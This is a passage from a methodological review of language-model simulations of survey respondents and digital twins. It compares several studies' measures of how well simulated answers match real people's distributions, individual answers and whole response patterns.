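The table only partly supports that conclusion. The model was no better than chance at identifying which side most Black Republicans were on, but its average error was slightly smaller for them than for Republicans as a whole. With just 121 people, the human percentages are uncertain by up to about nine points, enough to flip the majority on a close issue. Most clearly, the model did badly on Republicans of any race. Its error is smaller for the whole sample than for any party only because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

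Rarity may matter more elsewhere. Lam and colleagues cite a study of Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Small changes to the prompt can also shift the results for a group. Shor and colleagues took 200 respondents and shuffled the facts in their personas 100 times, without changing any wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the issue. Random variation between runs may account for some of this. Whatever the cause, a difference of a few points between two simulated groups of that size is weak evidence that the groups differ.

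### One group of customers

The most homogeneous sample among these studies comes from South Korea. Moon and colleagues used a shopping experiment from 2010 with 52 people, all aged 20 to 29 and about two-thirds men. The data had never been published, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Participants imagined doing a week's grocery shopping and saw three brands of instant noodles, one of them on promotion. The experiment used four kinds of promotion, such as a coupon or a free gift, making 12 combinations of promotion and brand. For each combination, participants said whether they would buy noodles, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take.

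Ten models answered the same questions. Their prompts described each participant's demographic traits, attitudes to shopping, weekly noodle consumption and existing brand preferences. Moon and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the distribution of human answers pooled across all 12 conditions.

The error for the number of packs is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. The pooled baseline was off by 0.64 packs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was off by 1.47, and GPT-5.2 by 1.97. Another baseline, which gives everyone the exact human average for the condition, was off by 2.67. Eight of the ten models fell between the two baselines, and the other two did worse than both. A model can therefore get the average number of packs about right and still miss how much customers differ.

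The decision to buy was no easier to predict. People bought noodles about 95% of the time, and four of the ten models predicted a purchase in every condition. None of the models predicted the purchase rates as accurately as the pooled baseline.

The models did much better at choosing brands. Five came closer to the human distribution than the pooled baseline did. The best, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, produced a pattern of brand choices across promotions that correlated with the human pattern at 0.96. This task was easier because the prompt showed which brand was on promotion and how much the participant liked each brand, for example 50% for one and 30% for another. The prompt also stated how many packs the participant usually bought in a week, but the models still did not produce a realistic spread of quantities.

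The pooled baseline is hard to beat because the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses the human answers it predicts. The experiment covers one product and 52 people, and it compares only distributions, so it does not show whether the models matched individual customers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of homogeneity, and no published study appears to vary how similar the people in a human sample are while keeping the model and the items the same.

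Shor and colleagues had one model answer the same 30 questions for each group, and its average error rose from 10 percentage points for the whole sample to 30 for Republicans. Narrowing the group further made little difference, with errors of 28 points for Republican men and 31 for Republican women. But Republicans differ from the whole sample in their opinions as well as their homogeneity, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The figures also measure the accuracy of percentages, not of predictions for individuals.

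A proper test could reuse existing predictions for a diverse sample. Researchers would draw smaller samples from it, all the same size, in which people are increasingly alike in age, education, income and party. They would repeat this for many different groups so that no single group's opinions decided the result. Range restriction alone should lower the correlations by a predictable amount. If they fell further than that, the model would be worse at telling similar people apart than its results on the diverse sample suggest.

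### What a validation on a homogeneous sample should report

Until someone runs that test, readers can judge a validation on a narrow sample only if its report describes the sample in enough detail. The report should list each trait in the personas and how much it varies in the sample, ideally next to its variation in the wider population. Ages in the noodle experiment had a standard deviation of 1.75 years, roughly a tenth of what is typical for adults. If age correlated 0.30 with some preference among the public, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.03 in this sample, so a model that showed no effect of age there would not be wrong.

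Researchers should calculate the correlation between simulated and real answers within the group, separately for each item, and report a margin of error. With 52 people, the margin is about ±0.27 for a correlation near zero, which is too wide to distinguish a useful model from a useless one. With Wang's 685 people per country, it is about ±0.08. A regression on the same traits, tested on people it was not fitted to, shows how much of the remaining variation the personas could have explained.

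Researchers should report spread separately from overall fidelity, because a single score can hide lost variation. Özkan shows that a slightly compressed distribution can score 88 out of 100 for overall fidelity while its SD ratio is 0.89. Researchers should also report the human spread alongside the simulated one, because members of narrow groups do sometimes agree. In the American election data used by Li and colleagues, more than 95% of members held the same view on abortion in 40% of the subgroups. Repeating the simulation also shows how much of the spread is stable. In Wang's study, an SD ratio of about 0.6 might have looked like moderate success, but hardly any of the variation within countries came from consistent differences between individuals.

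Finally, the same model should answer the same items without any persona, and again with only the trait that everyone shares, such as "a student at this university". If the full personas do no better, their details added nothing, as happened with Wang's country averages. Human answers also provide useful baselines, such as the pooled distribution in the noodle experiment or the item mean. Ahn and colleagues found that their model's largest errors were mostly on the items where the item mean is also least accurate.

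Another control is to make an irrelevant change to the prompt. Özkan found that such a change moved the average simulated opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.13 for a relevant change.

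## Whether simulated answers match the right individuals

A real simulation, like the shuffled model that predicted trust in the local council, can have the right spread of answers and still give most people the wrong ones. For example, Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the GPT-3 simulation of ANES participants and found a median SD ratio of 0.99 across four attitude items, which means the predictions varied almost exactly as much as the human answers. Yet they accounted for only about 11% of the differences between people.

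Judging such a figure requires knowing how consistently people answer the same question, because nobody can predict random day-to-day changes in their answers.

### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues divide an answer in three steps:

- answer = item mean + deviation
- deviation = stable signal + noise
- stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

A deviation consists of a stable signal, which recurs when the person answers the item again, and noise, which doesn't. The person signal is someone's stable average deviation across all items, which is positive for people who give everything high ratings. The person-by-item signal is the remaining stable deviation, such as a lasting fondness for one product.

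Suppose the toothpaste firm asks three people to rate a mint and a cinnamon toothpaste from 0 to 100, and repeats the questions so often that it knows each person's long-run average. One round of answers might divide like this:

| | Answer | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, mint | 80 | 60 | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| Ana, cinnamon | 30 | 40 | +5 | −10 | −5 |
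| Ben, mint | 55 | 60 | −5 | +10 | −10 |
| Ben, cinnamon | 25 | 40 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Chloe, mint | 45 | 60 | 0 | −20 | +5 |
| Chloe, cinnamon | 65 | 40 | 0 | +20 | +5 |

Ana rated the mint toothpaste 80, which is 20 points above the item mean. Her long-run average for it is 75, so 15 of those 20 points are stable and 5 are noise. Her long-run ratings of both toothpastes average 5 points above the item means, which is her person signal. The other 10 stable points reflect her specific liking for mint.

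Predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average error of 15 points in this table. Adding the person signal reduces the error only to 13.3 points, because knowing that Ana is generous with ratings doesn't reveal which flavour she prefers. Adding the person-by-item signal reduces it to 5 points, and this remaining error is noise.

Asking the same question in two survey rounds is enough to estimate how much of the variance in people's deviations across a whole sample is stable signal and how much is noise. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, any correlation between people's deviations in the two rounds must come from the stable signal, and it equals that signal's share of the variance.

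### How much of a deviation is stable

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected data that make this estimate possible. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four rounds, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. The fourth round repeated 88 earlier questions, 48 of them from classic experiments on judgement and 40 about whether to buy a product at a given price. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 repeated items with ordered answer scales, which people had answered twice about four weeks apart. The variance in deviations divided as follows:

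| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two kinds of signal add up to 61.2%, so even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.78 (the square root of 0.612) with a single round of answers. The person-by-item signal is about 8.5 times as large as the person signal, which means people differ much more in which things they rate highly than in how highly they rate things overall.

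This sample was broadly representative of the United States, but most of the stable signal should remain in a demographically homogeneous sample. For example, if demographic traits accounted for 5 of the 61.2 stable points, removing all demographic differences would leave 56.2 stable points out of 95, or 59%.

The share of variance due to noise depends on the items. It was about a quarter for people's support for ten policies, but almost half for the 29 items outside the policy task. No one has published the same breakdown for toothpaste ratings.

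### How much of the signal models predict

Ahn and colleagues score a model by the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations from the item mean, which they call de-meaned R². A model that gives everyone the item mean predicts no deviations, so it scores zero.

They also compared each model with that kind of predictor, an item-mean baseline that averages other participants' answers to the same item and uses no information about the person. In the table, accuracy runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means that every prediction equals the real answer. The definition varies slightly between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

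| Dataset and model | De-meaned R² | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Later studies of the same pool of people, GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments), a Qwen model trained on similar studies | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

Predicting the item mean for everyone was more accurate than the models in all four datasets. The comparison favored this baseline, which had human answers to the items it was predicting, while the models did not. Still, the result shows that a model can reach an accuracy in the seventies without telling people apart, so that level of accuracy is not evidence that simulated answers match the right individuals.

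On the Twin-2K-500 items, the 5.3% is about a twelfth of the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could explain. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own answers from four weeks earlier recovered 88% of the first and 58% of the second. The 58% is close to the 59% expected when earlier answers also contain noise, calculated as 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), where 37.5 is the part of the noise specific to single items. These earlier answers are a demanding comparison because the model never saw a person's reply to the question it had to predict.

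The model recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal in people's own support for the ten policies, but less than 1% on the 29 items outside the policy task, where the signal was almost as large. One possible explanation is that the personas stated each person's party and political ideology, which bear directly on policy but hardly on, for example, how someone judges a gamble. The ANES results fit this explanation. GPT-3's predictions accounted for 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

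Ahn and colleagues caution that this comparison can't show whether the personas lacked relevant information or the model failed to use it. Both probably contributed, since a regression trained on other participants' answers extracted more information from the same records.

### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's data, such as earlier survey answers. Toubia and colleagues prompted a model with each participant's answers, except those to questions they planned to repeat, and had it predict the missing answers. Their accuracy score is 1 for an exact match and falls in proportion to the distance between the prediction and the answer. The twins scored 71.7%, while people who answered the same questions twice scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins' accuracy was therefore 88% of the human score, which the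 researchers considered promising.

Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the human figure, so the 88% is less impressive than it sounds. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins reached 89.0% of human consistency and the item mean reached 92.6%. The 85% reported for interview-based agents is the same kind of ratio and needs the same comparison.

A simulation with a good accuracy score can still get the average answer to some questions wrong. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the human participants refused it, compared with 4% of their simulated twins.

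Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, they correlated the twins' answers with the participants' own. The average correlation was 0.197, equivalent to explaining about 4% of the variance. Correlations were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins carried some information about individuals, though very little.

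The two teams reached opposite conclusions because one relied on accuracy and the other on the correlation within each item. The new questions do not explain the disagreement, because the twins' accuracy was 74.8% in the new studies, slightly higher than in the original test, and their de-meaned R² was similarly low in both.

Peng and colleagues found that accuracy depended little on information about the person. A model given no personal information was 73.4% accurate, 1.4 points below the twins given full personal information. The twins' answers were also closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they represented.

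Accuracy can also hide an improvement. In an example from the same paper, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5. Only the second model's predictions show which person feels less in control. For one real outcome on this subject, personal data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

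Correlations within an item are a better test, but even the model without personal information reached a correlation of 0.08, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the version. Comparing only people who saw the same version would remove this effect.

Two of the paper's other findings are harder to interpret. Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others, which seems to conflict with the good results on policy support in Twin-2K-500. Party and ideology may predict whether someone supports a familiar policy but be poor predictors of how they react to the newer situations in these studies. Twins were also more accurate for political moderates. This could mean that the model captures moderates' views better, or only that their answers lie closer to the item mean, where almost any model is accurate.

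### Whole patterns of answers

Even a simulated sample with the right answer frequencies and correlations may contain nobody who answers the whole questionnaire as a real person would. Suppose four people and four simulated respondents each answer three yes-or-no questions:

| People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|
| no, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| no, yes, yes | yes, no, no |
| yes, no, yes | no, yes, no |
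| yes, yes, no | no, no, yes |

Half of the people and half of the simulated respondents say yes to each of the three questions, and in both groups the answers to any two questions are unrelated. Comparing the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between pairs of questions would show no difference between the groups, even though no simulated respondent gives the same three answers as any person.

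Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that detects this, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's full set of answers as a point and measures the distance to the nearest simulated respondent, averaged over the questions. It then takes the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes the people whom the simulation covers worst, and divides it by the same figure for real people and their nearest human neighbours:

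coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from people to simulated respondents) / (95th percentile of distances from people to other people).

A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample covers people as well as another human sample would. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two surveys, the World Values Survey and ANES, using only American respondents. They made each comparison within a group, such as women aged 30 to 39, whose members shared up to eight traits, and they gave those traits to the model. So many of the tests concern fairly homogeneous samples.

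| Source of the simulated answers | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula (answer frequencies and correlations) | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's answer frequencies corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

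Drawing each answer independently removes every link between a person's answers, yet it raises the gap only to 1.16 on the World Values Survey. The models' gaps of 1.20 to 1.28 are large by that standard. The statistical methods had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they tested them on. The correction in the last row also uses the human answers.

Measuring in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person, shows that the models failed in two ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 scored 0.72. Its simulated respondents stayed close to typical people and left unusual ones without a close match. On ANES, GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.17, so some of its respondents combined answers in ways that real people rarely do.

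Generating more respondents narrows the gap slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three small open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Extending the trend suggests that reaching 1 would take at least 500,000.

The main tests used mostly small models with little or no reasoning and showed them at most three of a respondent's earlier answers. Showing all the earlier answers narrowed the gap for every model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on ANES, but no setting beat the copula.

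The coverage gap measures whether a simulated population contains realistic people, which matters to a researcher looking for types of customers or voters. It does not test whether each simulated respondent matches the person it is meant to represent, so the score would stay the same if two simulated respondents swapped all their answers.

### Uses that need only averages or distributions

Many users of simulation don't need to predict specific individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) argue in *Synthetic Personalities* that a digital twin only has to represent a person closely enough to be useful, not completely. Ahn and colleagues accept that the standard depends on the purpose. Item-mean fidelity is enough to estimate what share of a population supports a policy, but a study of how opinions are distributed also needs distributional fidelity.

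Models can do well on such tasks while predicting individuals poorly. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, one version of the prompt asked models for the probability of each answer option. On the American questions, the pooled probabilities were very close to the real distribution, with a divergence of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). When the models gave single answers, the divergence was 0.06 to 0.09.

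Although the models produced better distributions, they predicted individuals no better than the demographic lookup table, even when near misses received partial credit. On ordered American items, the models' predictions were off by 0.56 to 0.72 scale points on average, compared with 0.54 for the table. On the international items, they were off by 1.83 to 2.27 points, compared with 1.74 for the table.

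Even users who need only averages have to check them. In the megastudy by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

Other uses require each simulated answer to match the right person. A firm needs this to predict which of its customers would buy a product, and a developer needs it to build an assistant that learns one user's preferences. A researcher also needs it when filling gaps in a real dataset with simulated answers and then testing, for example, whether anxious people avoid a product. If the simulated answers go to the wrong people, a real link between anxiety and avoidance will look weaker or disappear from the data.

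### Predicting choices between lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the weak findings on individuals. They wrote short biographies of fictional people that varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of these biographies and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose from the same pairs, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

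The baseline was the answer of one randomly selected person who had read the same pair of stories. This is easy to beat, because a single stranger has unusual preferences and sometimes answers carelessly. The natural equivalent of the item mean is the story that most people prefer. Few people saw any given pair, so the researchers could not observe this directly, but they estimated that people responded at random about 30% of the time and that, on average, 80% truly preferred the more popular story. Always predicting that story would therefore be right in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of cases.

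| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One random other person | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The majority's preference (estimated) | 0.41 | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| The person's own true preference (estimated) | 0.70 | 85% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than always predicting the majority's preference, just as the models in the four datasets did slightly worse than the item mean. Its prompt described it only as an adult American, with nothing to distinguish one person from another, so apart from random variation it made the same choice for everyone who saw a given pair.

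The study is still good evidence that a model can estimate average preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues calculate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. When it answered directly, its valuations of the 28 basic life stories, measured in income, also correlated closely with people's (R² = 0.84). The human results were unpublished when the model made its choices, so it cannot have memorised them.

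The researchers also gave the model each person's demographics and attitudes to matters such as risk, work and a long life. The correlation between the model's answers and that person's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. They say their study cannot establish whether models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

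## Describing people beyond their demographics

When demographic traits capture too little of how people differ, researchers can add detail to the persona. They can collect it from the person through an interview or earlier survey answers, have a model invent it, or draw it at random. Any of these methods can make simulated people less alike, but only details from the real person can give the model information about how that person differs from others with the same demographic traits.

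### Demographic personas as a starting point

A model can predict survey answers less accurately with short personas than with none. Prolific, an online survey platform, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products and added interviews run by an AI. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers asked a model how the answers would divide, without describing any respondents, and then had it simulate the 996 people one by one. With demographic personas, the error in the distribution of answers was about three times as large as with the direct question. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variance in the simulated answers, but the direct question still did better.

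Asking for a probability for each answer option, instead of forcing a single answer, reduced the error most, by 35–48%. If the error starts at three times that of the direct question, it would still be 1.6 to 2 times as large after this reduction. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure, since the method that reproduced the distribution worst was among the best at identifying the most popular answer.

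Prolific sells access to human participants, so it benefits when simulations do badly. (Peng and colleagues recruited their participants there, and Bhatia (2025) promotes this in a case study for the company.) However, academic work has produced similar findings. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared answers from two open models with more than 70,000 American answers to the World Values Survey. Describing people by several traits did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it significantly worse. Results for most questions barely changed, and the match worsened mostly on a few questions and for under-represented groups. Ratto found that models rarely reproduce which groups differ most, so demographic personas can mislead a researcher even about differences between groups.

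### Life stories written by a model

A model can expand a demographic profile into a life story with a childhood, a job and a circle of friends. The story makes the persona longer without adding information about the real person. Let G be the person's recorded traits, Y the person's answer and S a story that the model writes from G alone. Then

E[Y | G, S] = E[Y | G],

so the best possible prediction is the same with the story as without it. If the model invents a love of hiking for a 45-year-old nurse, that says nothing about whether the real nurse hikes.

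Invented details can still change the model's answers, sometimes making them less accurate. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that used model-written personas, the Democrats won every state, although Donald Trump won the real election. The more of the description a model writes, the less the simulated opinions match real ones.

Bang and colleagues tested life stories of about 120 words that left out political issues. They measured correlation error, the distance between the simulated and human correlations among survey items, after adjusting the answers to match the percentages within each party. On the policy survey, two samples of real people differ by 1.10 on this measure. With Gemma 4, the stories barely reduced the error, from 2.64 to 2.62. With Qwen3.8, the error fell from 1.65 to 1.46, but the simulated people became less consistent when asked the same question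 twice.

Another method, Anthology, starts without a profile. A base model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" many times, and researchers match the stories to real people by demographic traits. Bang and colleagues could not test Anthology in its original form because no base versions of their models were available and the assistant versions described themselves as AIs. Instead, they asked the models to speak as a randomly chosen American adult. With Qwen, the resulting personas overcorrected, making opinions on unrelated issues only 0.66 times as strongly correlated as they are among people. Stories from a base model might work better.

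### Interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used real people's life stories. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, covering subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart.

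The 2024 version put the interview-based simulations at 85% of people's own consistency. A 2026 revision reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and includes the baseline that such a ratio needs, which is to predict the most common answer for everyone:

| Prediction based on | Answers predicted correctly | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
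| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph that people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic personas barely beat always guessing the most common answer, but interviews beat it by ten percentage points, which is good evidence that interviews carry information about individuals. Further evidence is that simulations based on demographic traits agreed more often with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, than with the actual person (75% versus 61%), while simulations based on both interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73% versus 64%).

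The richer personas also made the simulated population more realistic. The SD ratio rose from 0.70 with demographic traits to 0.87 with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between items fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among people. In simulations of five social science experiments, demographic personas exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richer personas still exaggerated them by a factor of 4.9. These gains depend partly on the model, because the older GPT-4o lost little variance even with demographic personas.

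Peng and colleagues object that the data are not public and that outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews overlap with the test questions. In the revision, Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. They estimate that the transcripts still state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. If the model got every stated answer right, compared with 59% from guessing the most common answer, those questions would account for only about four points of the ten-percentage-point gain, and most of the gain would have to come from inference.

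However, interviews did not improve predictions of how the participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with interviews, 0.27 with demographic traits, and 0.28 when predicting the sample average for everyone. All the simulations leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that what people say about their values may not show how they act when money is at stake.

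Interviews also cost money, which weakens the main argument for simulation. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of questionnaires. But shorter interviews may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bulleted summaries gave 68.7%, so most of the useful information was in the content of the interviews rather than the wording.

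### Earlier survey answers

A firm that has surveyed its customers before already has some of this material. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* tests how much it helps, using a European survey of people aged 50 and over. The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to simulate participants from France, Germany and Spain. One set of personas contained seven demographic facts, and the other contained about 175 of the person's answers on health, work, money and family.

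The study tested 15 questions and measured the total variation distance between simulated and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Including survey answers in the personas reduced the average distance from 0.422 to 0.280 and improved predictions for 12 questions. The largest gains were for self-rated health and for needing help with medical instructions. Predictions about depression and changes in memory got slightly worse. The personas left out only the answer to the question being predicted, so the model may have inferred some answers from closely related questions.

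Simulated people with demographic personas also knew more than the real participants. One question asks how much €2,000 will be worth after two years at 10% interest, and nearly all the simulated people correctly answered €2,420. The distance from the human answers was 0.58, which implies that only about four in ten real participants got it right. With survey answers in the persona, the distance fell to 0.37, which is still large.

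Individual predictions improved less than distributions did. When people rated their chances of working full-time after age 63, the correlation between simulated and real ratings was 0.08 with demographic facts and 0.28 with survey answers. A random forest trained on other participants' answers reached 0.44 but reproduced the distribution much worse, with a distance of 0.60 compared with 0.33 for the simulation based on survey answers. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about predicting individuals or reproducing the distribution.

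The megastudy by Peng and colleagues offers a sterner test, because the new questions had little in common with the earlier ones. The full persona ran to about 128,000 characters. It included 279 personality questions, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences. The last column of the table gives the de-meaned R² that Ahn and colleagues calculated:

| Persona | Accuracy | Average correlation | De-meaned R² |
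|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full survey record | 74.8% | 0.197 | 4.44% |

Using the full record instead of 14 facts doubled the de-meaned R² but left accuracy practically unchanged. If everyone in a sample shared those 14 facts, the 2.19% that the facts contributed would disappear, leaving roughly two percentage points, or about half of an already small R².

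Switching to other models did not help. With full personas, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, below GPT-4.1's 4.44%. The regression that Ahn and colleagues trained on other participants' answers reached 9.00% with the same records.

Park and colleagues' results look much better, partly because they used a newer model and a different measure. The relevance of the added information probably matters too. Ahn and colleagues argue that a persona can reveal how much someone likes a particular thing only if it contains related information. In Park and colleagues' study, survey answers were better for predicting attitudes, and interviews were better for predicting background, work and religion. Neither helped with the economic games. For the toothpaste firm, a short record of each student's past purchases might well be more useful than a two-hour interview about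 their life.

### Random and stable differences

Researchers without personal data often try to get more varied answers by raising the model's temperature or telling it to be diverse. These methods can reproduce the spread of human answers without modeling the differences between people that cause it.

Two populations can both show 50% support for a new tax, with the same standard deviation, when in one, half of the people always say yes and half always say no, and in the other, everyone answers yes or no with equal probability each time. If a pollster asks again, nobody in the first population changes their answer, but about half of the people in the second do.

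Test-retest reliability captures this difference. For a simulated population it is

reliability = Var(E[Y | person]) / (Var(E[Y | person]) + E[Var(Y | person)]).

This is the same ratio as η², with each simulated person's repeated answers treated as a group. It equals 1 for the settled population and 0 for the coin-tossers. Bang and colleagues divide it by the correlation between real people's answers to the same items ten days apart. Some people change their minds in ten days, so that correlation slightly understates how consistent people are at any one time.

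On the policy survey, the best diversity instruction lowered the reliability of Qwen's demographic personas from 52% of the human level to 42%, and a higher temperature lowered it to 34%. Across all the usual remedies, including life stories, reliability ranged from 33% to 59% of the human level. Real people crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, while these simulated people did so in 14.9–18.1%. A researcher who surveyed these simulated people twice would find a shift in opinion that hadn't taken place.

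The remedies look better than they are because noise weakens every correlation. Suppose opinions on climate and taxes correlate at 0.20 among people and at 0.40 in a simulation. If added noise halves the reliability of both answers, the simulated correlation drops to 0.20 and matches the human figure, even though the simulated people have become less like real ones. Comparing methods at the same level of reliability prevents this error.

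For Gemma 4, by contrast, a higher temperature lowered reliability only from 98% to 90% of the human level, and opinions on unrelated issues remained almost twice as strongly correlated as among people. Raising the temperature added little noise because the model's probabilities were highly concentrated.

### Traits drawn at random

Bang and colleagues propose a way to give simulated people stable differences without including any respondent's answers in the personas, which they call latent-predisposition personas. Each persona starts with demographic facts, party and ideology, then adds three kinds of randomly drawn traits.

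The first draw sets political engagement, which is high for 25% of the personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. Next, the method rates each of six values, such as tradition or security, as not very, somewhat or very important, with equal chances. Finally, it decides how far the person departs from the party line on each issue. For every issue it draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then turns it into words:

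- If z lies within ±0.4k, the person's views are about the same as those of people who share their politics.
- Between 0.4k and 1.2k in either direction, they are somewhat more liberal or conservative.
- Beyond 1.2k, they are noticeably more liberal or conservative.

The value of k depends on engagement. For people with low engagement, k is 0.6, so they match the party line on 19% of issues and depart from it noticeably on about 47%. For people with medium engagement, k is 1.6, so they match it on 48% and depart noticeably on about 5%. Highly engaged people never depart from the party line, which fits the finding that their views are the most consistent.

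In one example, the persona is a white man in his thirties, a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. The draws make him noticeably more liberal than other Democrats on regulating banks and noticeably more conservative on taxes. The sentences describing these differences stay in his persona for every question, so his departures from the party line persist.

The researchers then give the model the persona and a question and record its probability for each answer option. They sharpen these probabilities, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.15. A 60 to 40 split becomes about 94 to 6, so the simulated person usually gives the same answer when asked again.

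The last step adjusts the answers to match crosstabs, the published percentages for Democrats, independents and Republicans. This shifts answers up or down the scale, but a simulated person who was more supportive than another in the same party does not become less supportive than them.

Sharpening works only if the personas already differ. When Bang and colleagues sharpened ordinary demographic personas from Qwen, personas within each party converged on almost the same answers, and the correlation error on the policy survey rose from 1.65 to 2.54.

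The fairest comparison sets every method's reliability at 90% of the human level. All of them also received the same adjustment to party crosstabs. The table shows the correlation error:

| Survey and model | Two human samples | Drawn traits | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3.8 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen3.8 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Spending, Qwen3.8 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
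| Policy, Gemma 4 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma 4 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Spending, Gemma 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Drawn traits had the lowest error in all six cases. After subtracting the error that two human samples would show, their error was 18% to 66% lower than that of the next-best method. The smallest advantage, for Gemma on spending, could be due to chance. Bang and colleagues chose the method's settings using Qwen and half of the policy sample, then kept them for the other surveys and for Gemma, changing only the names of the issues.

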